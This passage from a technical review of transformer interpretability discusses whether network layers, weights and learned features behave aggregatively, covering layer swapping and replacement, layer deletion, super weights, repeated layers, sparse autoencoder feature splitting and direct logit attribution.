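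Here $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ stands for the predictions after layers i and j swap places, and $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the predictions after layer j's connection strengths replace layer i's. Either layer's connection strengths can replace the other's, and the definition uses whichever direction gives the worse result.

### Why residual networks tolerate reordering

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream instead of passing on only the result. Let x be the stream before two neighbouring layers, and let f and g be the functions that compute what each layer adds. Running f and then g produces

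$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big)$$

The second layer receives x + f(x) instead of x. If f(x) is small, a first-order approximation gives

$$g\big(x + f(x)\big) \approx g(x) + J_g\, f(x)$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of first derivatives of g at x. It records how much each number in g's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. The two orders then come to

$$\text{f first:}\quad x + f(x) + g(x) + J_g f(x)$$

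$$\text{g first:}\quad x + f(x) + g(x) + J_f\, g(x)$$

The first three terms are the same, so swapping the layers changes the stream only by the difference between the cross-terms, $J_g f - J_f g$. Replacing f with g has a larger effect, because the result, roughly x + 2g(x) + $J_g$g(x), differs from the original by g(x) − f(x) and a smaller correction. If the layers' updates and their derivatives are all on the order of 0.1, replacement changes the stream by roughly 0.1 and swapping by roughly 0.01.

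Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove the result on order for the attention and MLP stages within one layer. The same algebra holds for any two smooth functions that add their outputs to a stream.

Networks without these residual connections lack this protection. Swapping two layers changes g(f(x)) to f(g(x)), and the two expressions share no leading terms.

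Two layers can be interchangeable even if they don't contribute independently. If the stream is a single number, x = 1, and the layers add f(x) = 0.1x and g(x) = 0.2x to it, they multiply the stream by 1.1 and 1.2, and either order yields 1.32. But adding the separate updates, 0.1 and 0.2, to the original input gives only 1.3. The missing 0.02 is the cross-term, which is the same in both orders, so comparing the orders doesn't reveal it. Detecting it requires running the layers in parallel, with both given the same input and their updates added to it.

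Mudarisov and colleagues ran this parallel test on the two stages within a layer. They first measured how much each MLP's output changed when it received the stream from before the attention stage instead of after it. In GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers, running the two stages in parallel in the 18 least sensitive layers raised the loss by only 0.02. Doing so in four of the most sensitive layers raised it by 0.29. The layers of this model therefore range from close to additive to far from additive.

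The cross-terms need not cancel, either. Suppose f writes into the stream that the country is France, and g raises the logit of "Paris" when the stream contains that information. Then $J_g f$ is large, but $J_f g$ is zero because f makes no use of what g writes. If g runs first, the model loses this increase in the "Paris" logit. The derivation therefore explains why residual networks can tolerate reordering, but not how much reordering a particular network will tolerate.

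### Shuffled layers in BERT and image models

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), an early source on this tolerance, reported that error rises smoothly as one shuffles more of a residual network's building blocks.

In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), Zhao, Pascual and colleagues extended the test to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 for analysing text rather than writing it. They tested a 12-layer version on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intact model was right 80 per cent of the time. Swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent on average, and swapping layers further apart generally lowered it more. When they held some layers in place and shuffled the rest at random, the median shuffled model fell to chance (33 per cent) only if three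 or fewer layers stayed in place.

To find the cause, they trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits. Without residual connections, swapping adjacent layers reduced accuracy from about 99 per cent to chance. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations, did not help. With residual connections around every layer, the same swaps barely reduced accuracy, as expected from the derivation.

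Zhao and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers are commutative because they compute very similar things. This does not follow, since the derivation shows that layers with quite different functions can also commute. Zhao and colleagues' own replacement test suggests that the layers do not compute very similar things, because accuracy fell to chance in models built from one BERT layer repeated twelve times. Three further rounds of training improved these models considerably, but this only shows what the layers can learn to do and is not evidence of what they did before that training.

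Residual connections alone do not make a network tolerate every reordering. Vision transformers have them too, yet Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, found that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from over 80 per cent to below 1 per cent when the layers ran in arbitrary order. The team then trained the models further, using a new random layer order for every batch of images. Accuracy in arbitrary order rose to between 63 and 67 per cent for the better variants of the method, but accuracy in the normal order fell, from 82.6 to about 75 per cent for one model. How much a given design depends on layer order is therefore partly a result of training.

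### Transformer Layers as Painters

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set of rearrangements. It compares a transformer's middle layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds some strokes or none, and passes it on. If all the painters understand the canvas the same way, the picture might survive a change in their order.

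Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. The team did not retrain Llama in the main experiments, but BERT's standard test procedure includes a short round of training. They tested Llama on science questions (ARC), commonsense completions (HellaSwag), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). They rescaled the scores so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1, then took the median.

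First they skipped single layers of Llama or switched neighbouring ones. Changing the first few or last few layers did serious damage, but changing the middle ones did fairly little. The residual stream vectors were also similar across the middle layers and different at the two ends. For the main experiments, they therefore left the outer layers alone and altered a growing stretch of layers around the centre.

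| Variant, from most to least damaging | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Repeat | Copies of the centremost layer replace all of them |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Parallel | All receive the same input, and the average of their outputs goes on |
| Reverse | All run, in the opposite order |
| Random order | All run, in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Looped parallel | The parallel arrangement runs three times in a row |

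Repeating the centre layer did by far the most damage, quickly reducing scores to chance. So a layer's neighbours do different things from it, even though the model tolerates their absence. The first-order terms in the derivation may explain why repeating is worse than skipping. Suppose ten layers each add an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Skipping all ten leaves an error of length √10, or about 3.2. Running one of them ten times omits the other nine updates and adds nine extra copies of its own, for an error of √(9 + 81), or about 9.5. Similarly, Sun and colleagues observed that activations drifted away from their normal range when the centre layer ran repeatedly.

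Reversing the middle layers did more harm than shuffling them randomly. Reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas a random shuffle does this to about half of them. Both did less harm than skipping the layers, so layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from the wrong neighbour.

The parallel variant differs slightly from the additive test described above because it averages the layers' outputs. A layer's output normally includes the stream it received, so the average for two layers is x + ½(f(x) + g(x)), and with ten layers each update shrinks to a tenth. The team reasoned that some layers contribute only after others have acted, and that running the parallel group in a loop lets them do so. They found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the group. But we would expect the same pattern if repetition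 merely restored the size of the updates that averaging had shrunk. Summing the updates instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

The results for Mistral-7B closely resembled those for Llama. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order, so tolerance varies even among transformers of similar size.

### Why mathematics suffers most

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most variants, including reversing layers, skipping them and running them in parallel, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell more slowly. When layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model had to find the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right multiplications but miscalculated them, giving $50.50 instead of $49.50 for three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each.

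Sun and colleagues infer that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order because some of the step-by-step work happens within a single pass through the network. Scoring may account for part of the difference, since GSM8K, like exact match, requires a long series of correct tokens, while HellaSwag only requires choosing among given endings. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because ARC is also multiple-choice.

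### Interchange against replacement

Garcia applied both tests to the same models. For GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers, Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 possible pairs, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The distance was below 0.05 for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. Most of the closest pairs lay between layers 4 and 8, counting from 0. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036, which is about the size of the change from 90 to 80 per cent in the "Paris" example. For layers 0 and 1 the distance was 2.60. Interchange gave similar results to replacement for neighbouring layers in this model.

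Whether layers were interchanged or replaced made a large difference in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26 had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334, six times as large. These two layers do different things, but their order matters fairly little, as with unlike stones in a heap.

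Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is about the same size, but most of its neighbouring layers could also replace each other. The replacement distance was below 0.05 for 27 of its 31 adjacent pairs. The interchange distance was smaller than the replacement distance for every pair, averaging 30 per cent of it. The ratio between the two distances is thus similar to that in Qwen, but the absolute distances are very different.

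This mattered when Garcia used the distances to choose which layers to delete. Garcia measured the harm by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Deleting three layers of Qwen raised perplexity by 10 per cent when the layers were chosen by interchange and by 48 per cent when they were chosen by replacement. In Llama, the increases were 40 and 39 per cent. A ratio between the tests is therefore not enough by itself to determine which layers can be deleted with little harm.

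Part of the gap comes from the definition, which counts only the worse direction of replacement. For Qwen's adjacent pairs, the mean replacement distance is 1.13 under this definition, 0.75 using the average of the two directions, and 0.37 using the better direction. Averaging the two directions hardly changes the ranking of pairs.

### How the gap develops

The gap between the tests is mostly a result of training. Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many stages of training, so Garcia could track the gap over time. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, replacement distance exceeded interchange distance by an average of 0.034 when the connection strengths were still random, and by 0.403 at the end of training. In the model with 410 million parameters, the gap grew from 0.035 to 0.263. The growth was unsteady and varied widely across pairs. At the end of training,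 the median gap in the larger model was 0.067 and the maximum was 2.36.

Garcia's preferred explanation is that layers specialize during training, which makes them hard to duplicate but leaves the order of neighbouring layers relatively unimportant. Switching off rotary position encoding, a common method of representing each token's position in the text, slightly widened the gap in Qwen, which counts against the alternative explanation that this encoding causes the gap.

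The derivatives in the cross-terms offer some further evidence. For each layer, Garcia estimated the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in its input. In the later layers of GPT-2-medium, apart from the last, this factor was around 1 or below. In Pythia-410M, it rose from about 1 in the middle of the network to about 12 at the end, so later layers can magnify the error from replacing a layer. They could also magnify the error from interchanging layers, so a small interchange distance suggests that the cross-terms were small or nearly cancelled to begin with.

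Interchange distance was smallest relative to replacement distance for adjacent layers. Garcia states that interchange distance never exceeded replacement distance in any pair tested, but the study's own results for small models contradict this. In two models of 152 million parameters trained from scratch, the ratio of interchange to replacement distance was typically about 0.35 or 0.56 for adjacent layers, but about 1.2 for layers three positions apart. In Qwen, the ratio rose from below 0.5 to nearly 1 over the same range.

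The cross-terms offer a natural explanation for this. Swapping two neighbouring layers reverses the order of only one pair. Swapping two layers with two others between them reverses five pairs, because each swapped layer also changes order relative to both layers in between. Replacing a layer with a copy of another, however distant, still changes only one layer's update. Small local changes of order can therefore have little effect on a network that depends heavily on the overall sequence.

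Two layers can have a small replacement distance without having similar connection strengths. Deleting layer 5 of GPT-2-medium raised perplexity by 5 per cent, but merging it with layer 4 by averaging their connection strengths raised perplexity by 677 per cent. As with separately trained networks, similar neurons may be in different positions in the two layers, so averaging can mix unrelated neurons.

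### Blocks that trade places

The choice of parts also matters for interchange. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied models that gain layers during training. Each model starts with four layers. At each stage, the training program copies a block of four layers from the middle and inserts the copy there, and the two blocks then train separately. The main models ended with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, and the team compared them with an ordinary model of the same size and design.

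They swapped single layers and then blocks of two, four and eight layers, keeping the order within each block. Swapping single layers did little harm to either kind of model, except near the input. The ordinary model deteriorated quickly as the blocks got larger, while the grown model lost relatively little from swaps of blocks of up to four layers. Swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle reduced the ordinary model to guessing, but the grown model still performed above chance.

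Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown model far more than swapping blocks of two or four. Reversing four layers changes the order of only six pairs of layers, while swapping two blocks of four changes at least 16, so the damage depends on which pairs are reversed. The layers within each block had distinct roles. The third layer, for instance, depended directly on the output of almost every earlier layer, and skipping the second layer disturbed the third especially strongly. The damage was greatest when the reversed layers crossed the boundary between two blocks.

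In this model, then, blocks of four layers come closer to meeting the intersubstitution condition than reversing individual layers would suggest. They resemble the chromosomes in Wimsatt's genetic example, since each block contains some of the model's organization. An experimenter who did not know how the model had grown could have missed this by testing only single layers or by drawing the block boundaries in the wrong places.

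Kapl and colleagues also found that swapping blocks did less harm to predicting the last word of a passage than to a simple reasoning task. In the reasoning task, the model reads a list such as "o=23, k=3, t=13" and must give the value of one letter. This task was multiple-choice, so the need to produce a long answer without a mistake does not explain the greater harm.

### What a small average change can hide

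A single average over many tasks would have hidden the fact that arithmetic in Llama and variable assignment in the grown models depend on the order of the layers. An average can also hide the effect of removing a layer. Garcia deleted the layer of Qwen3-8B that the interchange test ranked safest to remove, and perplexity rose by only 2.5 per cent. The model kept 96 per cent of its accuracy on HellaSwag but only 75 per cent on LAMBADA, where it must produce the exact last word.

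Averages over prompts have a similar weakness. For layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2-medium, the mean replacement distance over 100 prompts was 0.042, but the divergence on the worst prompt was 1.00. In the earlier example, the mean would correspond to the probability of "Paris" falling from 90 to 79 per cent, and the worst case to it falling to 24 per cent. The choice of prompts can also change the ranking. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest neighbours on varied prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry, but layers 1 and 2 were the closest on encyclopedia text alone.

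KL divergence has its own blind spot, because it weights each token by the probability that the original model gave it. Suppose an altered model gives a 1 per cent chance to a token that the original would almost never produce, and lowers every other probability in proportion. The divergence is only about 0.01, well below the distance for the closest pair in GPT-2-medium. Yet if this happened at every position, about 63 per cent of 100-token answers would contain the stray token. An experimenter concerned with rare failures would have to look for them directly.

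Small changes in a network's output can also reveal a lot about how the network is organized. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken apart a residual network of 48 blocks and shuffled the pieces. Park worked out which pieces belonged to the same block, then sorted the blocks by the size of the update each one made to the raw input. The sorted network's outputs already differed from the original's by a mean squared error of only 0.037. Park then went through the sequence repeatedly, swapping two neighbours whenever this reduced the error. The blocks nearly commute, so many of these swaps changed the output only slightly. After 122 swaps, the error was zero and the blocks were back in their original order.

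## Adding, removing and regrouping parts

Swapping two layers leaves a network with the same parts as before, whereas a test of the size-scaling condition adds or removes some.

Researchers usually remove one part, then two, then more, and plot the score against the number removed. The order of removal affects the shape of the curve even when the parts don't interact. Suppose four attention heads contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Lyon", a total lead of 10. Removing the largest contributor first leaves leads of 6, 3, 1 and 0, so the curve drops steeply and then levels off. Removing the smallest first leaves 9, 7, 4 and 0, so the curve gets steeper. Ranking the parts can therefore bend the curve without any interaction. Averaged over all possible orders, the lead falls in equal steps, to 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0. The same is true of any sum, so a bend in the averaged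 curve is evidence of interaction.

Deciding whether a change is one of amount or of kind takes some judgement. In Wimsatt's algebraic terms, a sudden drop suggests that no single rule generates the whole curve. Reading the output also helps to distinguish a change in amount, such as more arithmetic mistakes, from a change in kind, such as repeating a single word whatever the prompt. A score with a threshold, such as exact match, can make a steady decline look like a sudden drop, so plotting a continuous measure too is useful.

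### What replaces the missing part

In an ablation, experimenters can replace a part's output with zero, with its average over many texts or with its output on another input.

Suppose a head adds an average of 3 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" on ordinary text, 5 on "The capital of France is" and 1 on "The capital of Italy is". On the French prompt, replacing the head's contribution with zero lowers the lead by 5, replacing it with the average lowers the lead by 2, and replacing it with the value from the Italian prompt lowers the lead by 4. Zeroing measures everything the head adds, including what it adds on ordinary text. Using the average measures only how much more the head adds on this prompt than on ordinary text, and using the Italian value measures the effect of naming France instead of Italy.

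Each choice can also give misleading results. Zero and an average of many different vectors may both be far from anything the later layers received in training. A value from another input is one the network does produce, but it can carry false information, in this case that the country is Italy.

Zeroing a part can do much more damage than replacing it with its average. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small with an approximation. One approximation avoided 91.5 per cent of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the stream, and 87.6 per cent of the increase caused by replacing it with its average. The approximation's own error is the same in both calculations, so 8.5 per cent of the damage from zeroing equals 12.4 per cent of the damage from averaging. Zeroing must therefore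 have done about one and a half times as much damage.

### Deleting one layer at a time

Deleting a layer of a transformer is the same as setting its update to zero, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. Andreas Veit and colleagues tried this on image networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, the 2016 paper with the shuffling test described earlier. Deleting a layer from a network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance, but a residual network usually did almost as well without one of its 54 blocks. Its error rose smoothly as they deleted more.

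Veit and colleagues explained that a signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks provide $2^n$ paths, and each deletion removes half of the remaining paths. Ten deletions leave only 1 path in 1,024, so a smooth curve would be hard to explain if all paths mattered equally. But short paths are much more likely to survive. After ten random deletions from 54 blocks, about a third of the paths through five blocks remain, compared with about 1 in 2,800 of the paths through 27. Veit and colleagues found that relatively short paths carried most of the training signal. Treating the network as a sum of paths is exact only for linear blocks, because a non-linear block's response to a sum is generally not the sum of its responses to each term.

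In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models. They deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining, in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 to 32. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions, and the middle layers were the most robust. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. We would expect this from the first-order derivation for residual layers, since deletion removes a layer's whole update and a swap changes only the cross-terms.

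The first layer was an exception in every model. Deleting or swapping it made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the initial token lookup, which converts each token into the form the rest of the network uses. Swapping the last layer with the one before it had a similarly catastrophic effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

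These results give only the first point of a deletion curve for each layer. If any one deletion preserves 90 per cent of predictions, two deletions might preserve 81 per cent, or 89, or almost none. Other parts may also compensate for an ablation, with changes in their outputs that restore some of what it removed.

Published performance curves for larger deletions often include retraining. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a method that deletes the block of layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least, then "heals" the model with light training. Some open models pruned this way lose little performance until up to half their layers are gone. Such a curve shows how well a smaller network can relearn the behaviour, which is useful for compression but is a weaker test of what the deleted layers contributed.

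### Deletion during pretraining

The effect of deleting a layer also depends on how far training has progressed. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. They bypassed single layers, except the first and last, in copies of five models saved at different stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. On general text, bypassing a layer changed an average of 14.6 per cent of OLMo-2 7B's top predictions at the earliest stage and 13.1 per cent at the latest. For the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the average rose from 24.3 to 26.7 per cent.

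The ranking of layers by sensitivity was fairly stable, with a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring stages and 0.68 between the first and the last. The most-changed fifth of layers accounted for about two-thirds of the total change.

In six training runs of Pythia-160M, the share of predictions that changed when a layer was bypassed rose from 29 to 37 per cent during training. Bypassing a layer did more harm at the end of training because it removed a larger update, not because the later layers had become more fragile. Tao and colleagues found that the missing update had grown from 39 to 59 per cent of the size of the stream. When they rescaled the missing updates to the same relative size at both stages, the output's average response was about 9 per cent smaller at the end of training. The response also depended on the direction of the missing update, so its size alone would not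 have predicted the damage.

### Models that depend on a single weight

A large language model has billions of weights, or connection strengths. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing just one can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Llama-7B, for example, has a single such "super weight", in an early MLP. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm.

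The super weight produces an extremely large activation, which the residual connections carry through the later layers at a constant size, whatever the prompt. This activation suppresses stopwords (common words such as "the"). Without it, stopwords become much more likely and the model no longer produces meaningful text.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeats the experiment on five models, using the published locations of the weights. The ARC-Easy science questions have four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

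| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |

The conclusion for OLMo-7B depends heavily on the metric. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered most of the questions correctly, because a model can still rank four given answers after damage that ruins its ability to write text.

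Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the relevant matrices of five more models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations. The result shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, and the five models might still have super weights elsewhere.

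Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B while freezing the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 26 per cent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64 per cent, though they ran this control only once. They suggest that the super weights act as fixed amplifiers, and that changing them without adjusting their inputs therefore disrupts the network.

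A single channel, meaning one position in the activation vectors, can be just as critical. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing LLaDA's dominant channel made the model produce repetitive loops of tokens regardless of the prompt. The paper also reports that removing the strongest channel of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly on a small set of mathematics problems.

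When the parts are weights, some language models fail the size-scaling condition as clearly as a stone arch does. A curve of performance as weights are deleted in random order could easily fail to show this. Deleting a random 0.1 per cent of Llama-7B's weights removes about seven million of them, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing the super weight.

### Running layers twice

The condition also covers adding parts. The easiest way to add layers to a trained transformer is to run some of its existing ones again. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) reports doing this with a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B. With its weights unchanged, the model improved on every benchmark on a public leaderboard and took first place. Duplicating a single layer did nothing, and duplicating too many made the model worse. The developer infers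 that training forms circuits that span several layers and work only when kept whole.

The block scored best in a search, so some of its advantage could have been luck. However, dnhkng says in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that the search used only difficult mathematics questions and a test of emotional intelligence, which makes it harder to attribute gains across the whole leaderboard to overfitting.

Plain repetition has done less well in systematic tests. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried every block of layers in Gemma 2 2B, running each block three times. On WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous pronouns, every version did worse than the original, and some scored close to chance. Averaging the states from successive runs prevented these losses and raised accuracy from 68.8 to 69.5 per cent, but this gain is smaller than the standard error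 of 1.3 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer an explanation. Let g(x) be the stream after a block has acted on x. Plain repetition computes g(g(x)), which overshoots the values that later layers learned to use. Chen and colleagues instead take K smaller steps, each of the form

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{K}\big(g(x) - x\big)$$

If the stream is a single number and the block multiplies it by 1.2, one full run turns 1 into 1.2 and two full runs turn it into 1.44. Two half-steps, which each multiply by 1.1, turn it into 1.21, close to the result of one full run.

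Even with smaller steps, repeating a block helped only when the block was small. In Qwen3-1.7B, taking two half-steps through four middle layers raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. With six layers the score fell by 0.82 points, and with all 28 it fell by 27.7, to about half its original value. The half-steps are also a less direct test of adding parts than running the block twice at full strength, because they are designed to keep the total update near its normal size.

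In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and then trained them further. Only the smallest looped model beat both the same model trained without a loop and the best unlooped use of the same computing power.

### Features that split and merge

The reaggregation condition concerns how we group the parts. Grouping makes no difference when the parts' outputs add. For example, the twelve attention heads in a GPT-2 layer write the same total into the residual stream whether we count them as twelve parts or as one. Grouping matters more for learned features, because it determines which features there are.

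For a vector of activations x, a sparse autoencoder produces the approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalizes having many active features. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features.

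Features often split in larger autoencoders. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one, which the penalty on active features favours.

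To compare two autoencoders, Leask and colleagues inserted features from the larger into the smaller. If the smaller autoencoder's approximation improved, the feature carried information that it had lacked. If the approximation got worse, the feature duplicated something already there, and they could replace the smaller autoencoder's counterparts with it. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the autoencoder half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

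They then trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. It split a feature for Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of such component features, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so a merged feature may contain more than its identified components.

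Whether reaggregation holds here depends on the property. The approximation as a whole changes fairly little. From the smallest autoencoder to the largest, the share of loss recovered relative to zeroing rose from 91.5 to 98 per cent, and the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. But the effect of removing one feature depends heavily on the grouping. Removing "blue" from the list of six affects every blue shape, while removing "blue square" from the list of nine does not affect blue circles. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is correct and advise choosing one to suit the task, though they studied only two language models.

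### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components to sum to the original weights and as few of them as possible to be used on any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that components can add up to the weights and still have nothing to do with the network's mechanisms, just as a capacitor can be cut into arbitrary pieces whose masses add up to the total.

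Components whose weights sum to a network's weights do not generally produce outputs that sum to the network's output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 7 can be split into one component with weights 1 and 3 and another with weights 2 and 4. On an input of 1, the components alone produce 3 and 8, a total of 11, but the whole network produces 21. The other 10 comes from signals that pass through the first weight of one component and the second weight of the other (1 × 4 + 2 × 3). Non-linear units add further differences.

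*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each subcomponent reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output, and a remainder term makes the subcomponents sum exactly to the original weights. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, but only 205 on average at any one position in a text. Many in the attention layers spanned several heads, so they cut across the divisions that engineers designed.

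Bushnaq and colleagues train the decomposition so that any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed, fully or partly, without changing the output. If two components cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone alters the output. A test that removed all the apparently unnecessary parts at once would therefore discard both. Training on every combination should also discourage splitting, and they found less of it than in comparable methods that divide activations.

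The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent present but no remainder, and partially removing the unimportant subcomponents at random raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised it to 2.94, the loss the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also had an optimizer search for the most damaging removals among the unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They do not think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable. Still, a set of supposedly dispensable parts that can be removed at random with little harm can prove essential when the combination removed is chosen to do damage.

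### How to read a smooth curve

A smooth deletion curve is weak evidence that parts contribute independently, because spare copies of a part can also produce one. Lad and colleagues, for instance, suggest that the middle layers tolerate deletion because of redundancy or repair.

Suppose a model can answer many questions, and an experimenter removes each part independently with probability q. If each answer depends on one part, the expected share of answers that survive is 1 − q. If each answer has two parts that can each supply it alone, the share is $1 - q^2$, because both copies must go before the answer is lost. If each answer needs two parts working together, the share is $(1 - q)^2$. A model in which half the answers have spare copies and half need teamwork gives

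$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q)^2 = 1 - q$$

| Parts removed | One part per answer | Two spare copies | Two parts needed | Half copies, half teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 10% |

The mixture produces exactly the same straight line as independent contributions would, even though every answer in it depends on an interaction between parts. More data for the same average curve cannot separate the two cases, but they can be separated by removing parts one at a time and in pairs and recording the result for each question. An answer with two copies is lost only when both are removed, while an answer that needs two parts is lost when either is removed.

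## Writing the output as a sum of contributions

An experimenter can also leave a network intact and calculate how much each part adds to its output on a given input. For a transformer, this calculation provides the best argument for aggregativity, because if the final rescaling is held fixed, each logit is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution. It starts from the final vector written as a sum of terms $c_k$, each either the starting vector or what one part added. Before turning this vector into logits, GPT-2 and many similar models apply layer normalization. They subtract the average of the vector's entries from every entry, divide by the entries' standard deviation σ, multiply each entry by a constant learned in training, and add a constant vector.

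Only the division prevents us from treating each term separately, because σ depends on the whole vector. The analyst therefore records σ for the input in question and holds it fixed. The logit of token t is then

$$z_t = b_t + \sum_k \frac{u_t \cdot \tilde{c}_k}{\sigma}$$

where $\tilde{c}_k$ is $c_k$ after the subtraction and multiplication, $u_t$ is the row for token t in the matrix that produces the logits, and $b_t$ collects the constants. Each term in the sum is one part's direct contribution. If σ is 4 and three parts have dot products of 12, 6 and −2 with the row for "Paris", they contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5 to its logit. All the parts must share the same σ. If the analyst normalized each part's output by its own standard deviation, the contributions would generally not add up to the logit.

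Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used the method to find heads that matter when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. For example, they told Pythia-1.4b that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital. For each of the model's 384 heads, they calculated its contribution to the logit of "London" minus its contribution to the logit of "Warsaw". Over 200 prompts, some heads consistently raised the logit of the city in the prompt relative to that of the memorized city, and others consistently lowered it.

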